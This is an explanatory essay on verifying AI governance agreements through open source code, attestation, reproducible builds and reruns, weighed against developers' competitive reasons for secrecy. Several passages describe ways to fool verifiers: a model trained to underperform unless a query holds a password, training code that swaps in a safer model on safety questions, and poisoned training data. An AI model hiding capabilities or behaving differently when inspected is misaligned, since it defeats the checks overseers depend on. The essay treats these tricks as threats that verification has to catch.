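# Open-source code as a way to verify AI systems, and when developers would accept it

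## What a verifier of an AI system has to check

In AI governance, verification means checking whether a company or state follows a rule about how it builds or runs AI systems. The rule may come from a treaty, a law or a contract. A developer can make this checking easier by publishing its source code, the program as people write and read it, but it may have good reasons to refuse. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) explored how far the two countries could cooperate on checking each other's safety commitments.

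The prover is the party that has to show it is following a rule, and the verifier is the party that checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. In that paper, the prover may be a private company or a government answering for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. Under a treaty between rivals, each state is usually both prover and verifier. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists other verifiers: a customer who wants to know whether a translation service keeps documents private, a regulator tracing the cause of a car accident, and a developer wondering whether its competitors are cutting corners. These verifiers want evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true, though few of them will ever get certainty.

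### One claim, taken apart

One claim a verifier may have to check is "we trained this model as we declared". For example, the prover may have promised to keep material on biological weapons out of its training data, and to avoid training methods that produce agents able to plan far ahead. It then gives the verifier a declaration of how it trained the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives an idea of what a full declaration would contain: the datasets used and how the developer sampled them, the training scripts and their exact versions, the supporting software, the settings of the run, the type of chip, and logs with start and end times.

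The fullest account of what a verifier could do with such a declaration is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, a large group centred on Oxford. The report calls the declaration a training plan when the prover makes it before the run. A complete plan includes the data, the algorithms, the settings and the model's starting point, and anyone who has it should be able to produce nearly the same model, apart from some hardware noise. During the run, the prover keeps a transcript, which includes snapshots of the model as it develops. A "proof of training" is evidence that this transcript produced this model.

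The verifier has to establish that the plan obeys the rule, that the plan produced the model, and that the finished model behaves within any limits the agreement sets. It may also have to make sure that the model it tests is the one the developer deploys, a problem Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss at some length in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. These checks cover only what the prover has declared. As Baker and colleagues point out, the verifier must separately rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to do this in known data centres. The verifier records a fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving the building, and the prover must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.

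Source code mainly helps a verifier check whether the plan follows the rule. It also helps the verifier rerun part of the training. It doesn't help the verifier find a second training run that nobody disclosed.

### Code, data and weights

An AI model is made from code and data. The code sets out how to turn the data (text, images and so on) into a model, which consists largely of weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) distinguish symbolic artifacts from trained ones. A training script is a symbolic artifact because somebody wrote down its logic, and a competent reader can work out what it does. Weights are a trained artifact, and nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by looking at them. Publishing code is therefore useful because verifiers can read it, but the behaviour people worry about depends largely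 on the weights, which they can't read.

The code of an AI system also has several parts. Some of it prepares data and trains the model, and some serves the model, meaning that it runs the finished model and returns answers to users. An agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, needs further software to chain prompts together and call outside tools. Safeguards such as filters on inputs and outputs are code too. A verifier has to check the training code to confirm that a developer follows a rule about training methods, but the filters and serving software to confirm that it keeps a promise to block certain requests. A developer could publish either set of code and keep the other closed.

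The most contested portion is algorithm code, which defines how a model is trained or run. When Baker and colleagues discuss rules on code, they mainly mean this kind, which specifies the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its weights, and that procedure's settings. Algorithm code is a small part of all the code involved. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a typical set of 48 open-source projects that organisations use in production. Together with their dependencies, the projects came to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Much of the software beneath a closed AI system is therefore already public, but there is too much of it for any inspector to read in full.

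The case for openness is easy to make for the tools that do the checking. Harack and colleagues want verification systems designed and built in the open as far as possible, so that both sides and outside experts can look for flaws. They would keep the test questions secret so that no developer can train its model to pass them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and reports on its use. Its designers also recommend openness, with the processor built from open-source components so that the public can audit it. Tools like these needn't contain any of the prover's discoveries, so opening them gives away little compared with opening the prover's own algorithm code.

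### Publishing, releasing weights, showing in private

A developer can publish source code, release weights or allow a private inspection, and can do any one of these without the others. Publishing source code lets everyone read how the system works. Releasing weights lets everyone run the model, but may reveal very little about how the developer made it. In a private inspection, only chosen people read the code, and they must keep it confidential. Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei already show governments source code in tightly controlled rooms.

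*The Open Source Definition* (Open Source Initiative, 2006), the standard reference for ordinary software, states that open source means more than access to the code. The licence must let anyone modify the program and pass it on, and may not exclude any group of people or field of use. The code must also come in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, without deliberate obfuscation.

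The Open Source Initiative has a separate definition for AI, version 1.0, based on the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. It requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may describe data they cannot share instead of releasing it. Anyone who calls weights open source must also supply the code and data information behind them.

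Much of this doesn't matter to a verifier, who wants to read the code and perhaps run it, not build a product on it. A developer could publish under a licence that forbids all commercial use and still give the verifier everything needed from the code. The clause on form does matter, because verification requires complete, readable code, and a reader can learn almost nothing from scrambled code even when it is public.

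### The Oxford proposal

Harack and colleagues discuss open code as a verification measure in an appendix, where they address a difficulty with algorithm code. This code may be the most sensitive thing a prover declares, because it contains many of the prover's discoveries, but it is also a good place to hide a violation.

In their example, the prover has found a better training method that nobody else knows about. It declares a training run of modest size, but the new method makes the resulting model much stronger than the verifier would expect from such a run. The training code also teaches the model to perform poorly unless a query contains a certain password. The verifier tests the model without the password, sees the middling abilities it expected, and approves it. The prover can then use the password to get abilities well beyond what the rules were meant to permit. Someone who could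 read the algorithm code and search the data automatically might find the trick.

Automated tools could check the code and should catch obvious tricks, but they can also expose the prover's secrets. If the verifier submits a program that checks whether the prover's code uses a particular technique, it learns something about how the prover trains models, and it could learn a lot from a long series of such checks. The prover may therefore insist on seeing each checking program first and refusing any that would reveal too much. But once it has seen the program, it can write code that passes the check and defeats its purpose. Harack and colleagues expect "a kind of dance" between the two sides and admit that they don't know where it would end.

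The paper then lists seven ideas for making progress, including open-source code, which it covers in two sentences. It calls open-source code an "extreme transparency measure" and describes a scenario in which the prover has no security concerns about its code and so no reason to object to inspection. In that scenario, the prover and verifier no longer have to go back and forth over checks, because no check can leak what is already public, and the verifier can run its checks on its own copy without showing them to the prover.

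Publishing the code simplifies the verifier's job equally whether or not the code contains anything worth protecting. But a developer whose code does contain valuable secrets gives them all up as soon as it publishes. Another proposal, algorithmic escrow, tries to reduce that loss by having the developer commit to its code now and publish it later.

### What disclosure costs the prover

The analysis of this drawback comes from arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though weapons are expensive and both sides could often do better with a limit, because inspectors who check compliance also see other things. This is the transparency-security tradeoff, in which information that shows a party is complying may also make it less secure. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but a state could dispel that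 fear by letting inspectors in.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. The first will keep its promise if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right side is the state's temptation to cheat. A secret effort to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, in which case the state gets W, its payoff from conflict once armed, instead of V, its payoff if the deal collapses. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates over having no deal, and a state that cheats loses its share either when the new weapons appear (probability λ) or when they don't but monitoring catches the attempt (probability τ(1 − λ)). The factor δ discounts the future. Better monitoring means a higher τ, which raises the expected loss from cheating. Below some minimum τ, that loss no longer outweighs the temptation and the deal fails.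 Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

Openness also has a ceiling. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and past a certain point it would rather exploit what it knows than keep the deal. If the floor is above the ceiling, no level of openness makes an agreement possible. If openness does the monitored state no harm, there is no ceiling, and in the model a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat and even if monitoring is imperfect.

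The historical cases partly support the model. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count.

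How bad the tradeoff gets depends on what other secrets are "colocated", in Coe and Vaynman's word, with the thing under inspection. Inspectors checking a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs visit a few large plants, but checking a ban on turning that material into bombs could take them through many military bases. With AI, an inspector walking through a data centre learns little of value, according to Harack and colleagues. Algorithm code is close to the worst case because the secret is often the same few files that the verifier needs to see.

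"No security concerns" therefore describes the special case in which disclosure does not harm the prover. The prover's code may contain nothing a rival wants, or the rival may already have it. Harack and colleagues observe that the tradeoff disappears where intelligence agencies can be expected to have found out everything an inspection might expose, because "there is nothing more to reveal".

The arms-control result only partly applies to publishing code. In the model, only the monitoring state learns anything, but published code reaches every competitor and attacker. A prover could therefore be comfortable with its verifier seeing the code and still have reason not to publish it. The model also assumes that a willing state can make detection as likely as necessary by opening more sites. Publishing code alone can't do this, because it doesn't make undeclared training runs any easier to find.

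### Where people disagree

Those who favour publishing the code argue that anyone could then study it, build the program independently (a reproducible build) and compare the result with a chip's signed report of what it is running (remote attestation). Some developers would keep the code closed because it contains research they paid for and their rivals would get it free. Others object that criminals and hostile states would read it too. A more technical group wants to check systems without publishing their code, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* surveys zero-knowledge systems, which can prove that a particular model produced an answer, or that each training step used the declared data, while revealing nothing else. Some doubt that the code would prove much. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody can currently retrain a model and get exactly the same weights, so even an intact weights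 file with a valid fingerprint does not show that the declared procedure produced it.

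## The case for publishing: how open code simplifies verification

Suppose a developer has published the code of an AI system and declared how it uses the system. A verifier can read the code, build the program from it, confirm that the developer's chips run that same program, look up the version in a public list, and rerun a sample of the declared work. Most of these steps are possible in some form with secret code, but each then needs an arrangement to protect the secret, which both sides have to agree on.

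### Reading the code

Verifiers have to read the code first, because the later steps only show that a particular program ran. If that program contains a trick, the developer can still prove that it ran.

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, explain why reviewers can check ordinary software by reading its code. A program's text is clearly linked to what the program does, so a developer who hides a function in it can expect reviewers to find it eventually. Baker and colleagues give two examples of tricks in AI code. Training code could skip training and overwrite the model's weights with finished values that the developer has hidden in the data. Code that runs the finished model could swap in a safer model whenever a question touches on safety.

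To catch false training code, they suggest that the verifier insist on a fixed structure. In ordinary training, called gradient descent, the program measures the model's error on a batch of data, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error (the gradient), and shifts the weights accordingly. Step i looks like this:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ)), then Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ).

Here W is the weights, X the batch of data, f the model, L the measure of error and u the rule for updating the weights. The rule u receives only gradients, so it can't copy out weights hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues would also cap its length, for example at 10,000 characters, which is too short to hold the billions of numbers in a large model. A doctored measure of error could still pull the weights towards a target the developer had prepared, so somebody has to read L, but they now know which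 few pages to study.

Software can do some of this reading. An AI model can search code for suspicious features. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program behaves in a certain way, though it restricts how engineers write code and slows them down. Anyone can also keep a copy of published code and search it again when the tools improve, so a developer who wanted to hide something for years would have to hide it from future tools too.

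### Matching the code to the running program

Publishing code helps verification only if the developer actually runs that code. To check this, the verifier turns the published source code into a program, a step called the build, and compares the result with the developer's copy.

Two builds of the same code usually differ, even if nobody has tampered with either. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch et al., 2026) lists the usual causes: build tools write the date or a folder name into the program, process files in a different order on different machines, or generate random labels. Developers can remove these differences to make the build reproducible. According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, the standard reference, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same code, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical copy. The verifier can then compute a digest of its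 copy and work with that instead of the whole program. A digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

The developer's program is on a machine the verifier can't see, so the verifier needs the machine's hardware to report on it. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, an area that shields its contents from whoever operates the machine. In remote attestation, the chip computes the digest of a program when it loads into this area, then uses a key that belongs to the hardware to sign a report containing the digest. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out the three checks the verifier makes on the report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The digest must match the one the verifier expects, known as the reference value. And the report must include a random number that the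 verifier has just sent, so that the developer can't replay an old report.

The reference value is the weak point, and open code makes the most difference there. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that a verifier with open code and a reproducible build can compute the reference value itself. With closed code, the verifier has to get the value from someone else, usually the developer, and a match then shows only that "something with this digest is running". A developer could also publish the compiled program without the source code. The verifier could then compute the digest, but it would have to work out what the program does from machine code.

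Attestation covers one machine at one time. A large service runs on many machines and changes often, and a dishonest operator might keep an honest version for inspectors and another for everyone else. A transparency log, which is a public list of the versions an operator may run, makes this harder. The operator can add to the list but can't change existing entries. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes the usual design, a Merkle tree. The log computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on up to a single top digest that represents the whole list. Altering an old entry changes the top digest, so a reader who has kept an earlier one can detect the change. The operator could still show different lists to different people. Readers can catch this by comparing their top digests, or independent witnesses can monitor the log.

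A log helps only if every version goes into it, so the user's software should refuse to connect to a program whose digest isn't in the log. A log of closed programs shows when the developer changed something, but not what changed. The log is much more useful when the code is open, because each entry then leads to source code, and a reviewer who has read one version only needs to read the changes in the next.

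Tinfoil (2025), which runs AI models inside trusted execution environments, combined most of these measures. It published the code for the protected area, kept it short enough to fit in a single language model prompt, had the code-hosting site GitHub build it automatically, and recorded each version in a transparency log. In January 2025 it was still working on reproducible builds, so its users had to trust GitHub's build. Few such deployments have a build that outsiders can reproduce.

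### Rerunning the declared work

A verifier may not trust the chip at all, especially if a rival state's company designed it. Rerunning some of the work gives the verifier evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's report.

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier can check training. The developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights during training. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, runs the declared code on the declared data from the earlier one, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. If a tenth of the segments between checkpoints are false, a verifier that reruns just 30 segments has only about a 4% chance of missing every false one. For a finished model, the verifier reruns a sample of the questions users asked and compares the answers.

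A developer might still be able to prepare a false record that passes. It could join pieces of two different training runs, so that only the rare joins would look wrong. A random sample would probably miss them, so a better defence is to run tests that take little compute on every segment. The verifier can also require the developer to choose the starting weights and the order of the data at random, in a way the verifier can check. This defeats any fraud that depends on a carefully chosen sequence. Researchers have tested these defences only a little, and a random order is impossible when the model generates its own training data as it learns.

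Rerunning declared work also helps a verifier detect undeclared work, which published code can't expose by itself. A verifier can use a power meter to estimate a data centre's total computing, but to detect hidden work it also needs to know how much the declared work should have used. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates a limit on how much hidden computing the meter could miss. The limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34 when the verifier can rerun the declared work and also knows how fast the developer's chips ran it. Without on-site sensors to measure that speed, the limit stays at about 1, and rerunning adds almost nothing.

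*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a related method, in which the verifier records the electrical signature of each declared task and then looks for anything that doesn't match. The check worked when the verifier had a recording of every declared task and failed when one was missing. The verifier also has to control how the recordings are made, which is easier if it can run the tasks itself.

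Besides the published code, the verifier needs checkpoints and data to rerun training, or the weights and users' questions to rerun a finished model. If the developer keeps these secret, the rerun has to take place somewhere both sides trust. Even then, open code lets the verifier prepare its tests at home, and nobody has to protect the program itself.

### One service, with open and closed code

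In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe a service they built that combines open and private code. A developer offers an AI agent to the public and declares that every answer passes through a safety filter. The filter is open source, and so is the wrapper, a small program that contains the filter and carries messages to and from the agent. The agent stays private and loads into the protected area only after the chip has computed the wrapper's digest.

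A user, or an expert the user relies on, reads the wrapper's code, builds it and computes its digest. The user then asks a question and receives an answer with a signed report, which contains the digest of the wrapper that ran and a second digest computed from the question and answer. The user checks the signature and both digests, which takes about five milliseconds. To test the system, Jin and colleagues changed one line of the filter's code, and the check detected the change 10 times out of 10. It also detected all 100 altered answers and all 100 altered reports.

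The protection made the filter and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a typical unprotected one that could run the agent. The slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that using a protected graphics chip slowed a fairly large model by less than 1% on long inputs.

The user now knows that the filter ran, but not that the answer is safe. One of the filters in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest developer can study an open filter to find ways past it. But the developer proved its claim by publishing only the filter and the wrapper, without revealing the agent, which is what competitors would want to copy.

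If the developer keeps the filter closed, the user receives the same kind of report with the same valid signature, but can compare the digest only with a number the developer supplies. The program behind it might be a strict filter, a weak one, or one that lets everything through at certain times. To learn more, the user needs someone to inspect the code. The developer and its users must agree on an inspector, where the inspector works, which tests to run, and how much of the result to reveal. They must repeat at least part of this for each new version. Automated audits inside a protected chip could replace some of the inspector's work, but both sides would then have to check the auditing program, which must itself be open.

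### What secrecy adds

Between states, these arrangements could become extreme. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped after an inspection. They describe a neutral data centre that both sides monitor, where inspectors see only what the prover has agreed to show and send out a single bit for each judgement, compliant or not. Afterwards, the inspectors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. They might even live and work for years in places with no outside connection, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most cases. Inspectors of public code need none of these restrictions, because they learn nothing secret.

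Open code also simplifies the build. *Kettle* (2026) describes a service that builds programs inside a protected chip and attests to the result. To keep code secret, a customer must first obtain and check a report on the empty machine, then send the code over an encrypted connection that ends inside it. Neither step is needed for open code, and the guarantee is equally strong.

Each side fears what the other could learn from tests run on the code, so they have to negotiate which tests to allow. Once the verifier has its own copy, that negotiation is also unnecessary.

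Harack and colleagues use a military example to illustrate a deeper problem behind that negotiation. A verifier could use a secret test to find out whether the prover's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so discover a weakness in the prover's army. The prover therefore needs some way to check the test. If the verifier won't show it, a program has to check it instead, and then somebody has to make sure that the program can be trusted, and so on without end.

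Harack and colleagues suggest several partial remedies, but don't claim to have solved the problem. Assessors from neutral states could look at the tests, or many parties could write tests independently and compare the results. The verifier could also commit to its test by handing over a digest before seeing the program that will check it. But each checking program works only once this way, because the verifier can prepare for it the next time.

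Publishing the code prevents the regress for tests of code, because there is no secret for a test to extract. It doesn't help with the camouflage test, which examines a model. As long as the model's weights are secret, the two sides still have to agree on which tests of the model to allow.

### Many readers and open trials

When the parties distrust each other, they struggle to agree on an inspector. The verifier has little reason to believe a clean report from an inspector the prover chose, and the prover fears that an inspector the verifier chose is a spy. If the code is published, each side can use its own experts, and neutral universities and companies can examine it too. The parties also don't need to trust these reviewers as much, because anyone who finds a fault can point to the line of code and everyone else can check it, even if the accusation comes from a hostile state.

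OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes that several outsiders can build the same program, agree on the correct result and treat any deviation as suspect. Most users lack the skill to do this, but as Wilde and colleagues point out, a few skilled people can check the digests and publish them for everyone else to use. A developer that wanted to deceive its users would have to avoid detection by all of these people.

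Public code is also easier to examine, because anyone with a copy can search it and run it step by step in a debugger. Matthews (2022) advises lawyers dealing with forensic software to ask for code that their experts can examine in both ways.

Open training code also lets the verifier check how strong the prover's methods are. Harack and colleagues suggest using the prover's algorithm to train small models on data that everyone knows to be clean. Performance usually rises along a fairly smooth curve as computing grows, a pattern called a scaling law. The verifier can extend this curve to estimate how well the declared model should perform. If it performs much worse, the prover may have hidden some of the model's abilities, for example behind a password.

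This trial and a reading of the code can each catch a lock that the other might miss. It is unclear whether a prover would need special code to lock a model's abilities or could do it through the training data alone. Small models trained on clean data won't have a lock that depends on the training data, so their scores will show what the algorithm can really do. But they may still have a lock that is in the code, which a reader would have to find. Baker and colleagues warn that scaling laws are imprecise and may hold only within limits, so a small shortfall in the scores would prove little.

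If the algorithm is public, any laboratory with enough chips can run the trial on data of its own choosing and publish the curve. Harack and colleagues propose the trial for secret algorithms as well, but the prover then has to consent each time.

### The Swiss Post voting system

Switzerland provides the best-documented example of what outside readers can find. Swiss Post, the national postal service, wanted to introduce a new online voting system developed with the Spanish company Scytl. Swiss law required it to publish the source code, which it did on 7 February 2019. IPC's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) reported that more than 3,000 people took part in a public test that began later that month.

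On 12 March, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that someone inside the system could change votes without detection. The system passed encrypted votes through a series of servers that shuffled them, so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. Each server had to prove that it had put out the same votes it took in. The proof relied on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: a server fixes certain values in advance without showing them, and can't change them later. A commitment to the values a₁, …, aₙ has the form

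C = Hʳ · G₁^a₁ · … · Gₙ^aₙ,

where r is a random number, and H and the Gs are fixed numbers that should have no known relation to one another. If a server knows the exponents eᵢ for which Gᵢ = H^eᵢ, it can claim to have committed to different values b₁, …, bₙ. It only has to replace r with r + Σeᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), and C stays the same. In Swiss Post's code, each server made these numbers itself by picking random exponents, which gave it exactly the secret it was never supposed to have. It only had to keep the exponents instead of erasing them. Lewis and colleagues produced false proofs that passed the system's own checks.

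Two other researchers, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, had found the flaw independently. Earlier reviewers had either missed it or failed to get it fixed. Scytl had a formal proof of security, but one of its assumptions was that the shuffle was sound. CyberScoop quoted Lewis asking why repeated audits had missed the problem. According to Expatica, Swiss Post acknowledged that the error had come to light in 2017. If so, somebody had known about it for about two years, and it was still in the code when the public got to read it.

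Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reported that the government said the system did not meet the legal requirements. Researchers then found another flaw, which affected the older system that some cantons already used, and Swiss Post withheld that system from the national vote on 19 May. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, in *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting*, said that it had no sign of manipulation in earlier votes and was satisfied that publication and the public test had exposed the weaknesses. In July, Swiss Post stopped offering the older system. It later developed a successor and releases the source code and documentation for that too (Kummer, 2022). The discovery also affected Australia. Open Privacy's *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* records an emergency repair during an election in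 New South Wales.

However, Swiss Post attached conditions to its publication, including a confidentiality agreement for anyone who registered for official access. Lewis and colleagues refused to sign it and worked from a leaked copy instead, so they were free to publish what they found.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The second case concerns the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program New York City's medical examiner developed to estimate how likely it was that a sample containing several people's DNA included a suspect's. ProPublica reported that the office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 and successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to see the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, became the first to order disclosure of the code to the defence, in *United States v. Kevin Johnson*.

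Nathaniel Adams, an expert for the defence, read the code and found a function that threw away data under certain conditions, according to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. The laboratory had not mentioned this function in testimony or in its scientific papers, and the function contradicted the method described there. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reported that the review revealed a flaw that tended to make the software overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

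Adams made his discovery in a private inspection, so the case is stronger evidence for reading code than for publishing it. Publication changed who could use the discovery. The judge's order had barred both sides from sharing or discussing the code, so people in the other cases could not examine it. ProPublica asked her to lift the order, and she did in late 2017. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* accompanied the release of the full code on GitHub. By then, the medical examiner had phased out the program.

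### What carries over to AI

In both cases, people had written the faulty code line by line, and readers could follow what it did. The same is true of an AI system's filters, the software that serves the model, and its training scripts. A line in a training script that locks a model's abilities behind a password is much like the function that discarded DNA data. The owner's description omits the line, but a reader who reaches it can see what it does.

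People can check code by reading it, but they can't check the weights this way, or in practice the training data. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer can plant hidden behaviour in a model by adding a few poisoned documents to a training set too large for anyone to inspect thoroughly. Thousands of volunteers could then read every line of the code and find nothing wrong.

The readers in Switzerland and New York also had something precise to compare the code with. Lewis and colleagues had a published mathematical protocol that stated the properties the random numbers must have, and Adams had the laboratory's own account of its method. Readers of AI code would have the developer's declaration. They can find code that contradicts it if the developer specifies which data the scripts load, how they update the weights and when the filter runs, but not if the developer only promises to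 train responsibly.

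## The competitive objection: what a developer loses by publishing

Training code contains the results of expensive research. A developer tries many ideas, most of them fail, and the ones that work end up in the code. A competitor who reads it can save a lot of money by skipping the failures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released.

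### What developers have said

OpenAI made this objection in 2023, when it withheld details of GPT-4's size, design, data and training method from the model's technical report. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to do the same thing. In 2024 the company released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

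Anthropic more recently told investors how much it depends on its research when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that plan has an obvious reason to guard the code its models are helping to improve.

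Meta used to argue against this objection. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could release its models because selling access to them wasn't its business. In February 2025 Meta still called open-sourcing AI "essential" to American leadership and praised it for giving people expensive technology for free, which a company selling that technology would object to. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", though he gave safety as the reason.

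### Why publication is final

A developer that publishes its code cannot take it back, since anyone can copy it and pass it on indefinitely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the same point in *Beyond the Binary* about released weights, which they write have "no undo button". They accept competitive advantage as a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a system, but they want developers who call a release "open" to specify what they left out.

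Once a developer publishes its code, the law does little to stop competitors from using what they learn from it. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it, and only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that posts its training code online therefore gives up trade secret protection for everything the code reveals. Copyright still protects the program's text but not its method, so a competitor could read the code and write its own version without copying the text.

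A licence that forbids commercial use has the same gap, and is also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. A patent would at least cover the method, but the patent holder would have trouble finding out if a competitor used it to train models inside its own closed data centre.

### What a secret method is worth

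Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs to get the same result. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

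This gives a rough way to turn a secret into months of lead. Suppose a developer finds a method that cuts the compute for a training run by a factor of k, and the rest of the industry halves its needs every T months. The others will have caught up after t months, when 2^(t/T) = k, so the lead is

t = T · log₂ k.

The developer also saves a share 1 − 1/k of the cost of each run. The table shows the saving for a run that would have cost $1 billion in computing without the secret method. The last column assumes that progress has since become twice as fast.

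| Cut in compute (k) | Saved on a $1 billion run | Lead if needs halve every 8 months | Lead if they halve every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $91 million | 1.1 months | 0.6 months |
| 1.5 | $333 million | 4.7 months | 2.3 months |
| 2 | $500 million | 8 months | 4 months |
| 3 | $667 million | 12.7 months | 6.3 months |

A developer's code contains many such methods, and publishing it reveals them all at once. If together they put the developer a year ahead of a competitor, they reduce the computing needed for the same result by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. After reading the code, the competitor could get from $1 billion of computing what would previously have cost it $2.8 billion.

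These figures are only as reliable as the eight-month average, which hides very uneven progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains had come from. The earlier estimate implied an improvement of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important innovations one by one on small models, they could explain less than a factor of ten. Most of the improvement they could eventually account for came from switching from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute.

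Most secrets in a training codebase are probably worth a lead of a few weeks over competitors, and a rare one might be worth years. A secret's value also depends on who reads the code. A method that helps only at enormous scale may be of little use to a small laboratory, but it would help the developer's largest competitors a great deal.

The last column of the table is there because progress seems to have sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises the findings. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In their main analysis, a score combining many benchmarks rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other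 reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR measured the models' capabilities, so its figure can't simply replace the eight-month estimate. But it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, so better methods are a likely cause. With faster progress, a secret still saves as much per run as before, but it keeps its value for less time because competitors can find a substitute sooner.

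### What Anthropic redacted

METR's study also shows that the competitive objection can extend beyond code. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on several stages of training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff, but it had the right to redact anything non-public from the published report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this confidential material could help other developers speed up. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

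Going by METR's description, none of this evidence was source code. Much of it was measurements and forecasts, from which a competitor could learn what is working but not how to do it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also withheld its analysis of what might slow its research down. A competitor could use that analysis to decide where to put its own effort. If Anthropic considers this information too revealing to publish, it is very unlikely to agree to publish its training code.

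Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

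A developer with a valid reason for secrecy can also use it to hide embarrassing information, which makes verification harder. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and an outsider can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a discovery or the company's image. METR had negotiated a partial safeguard that let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

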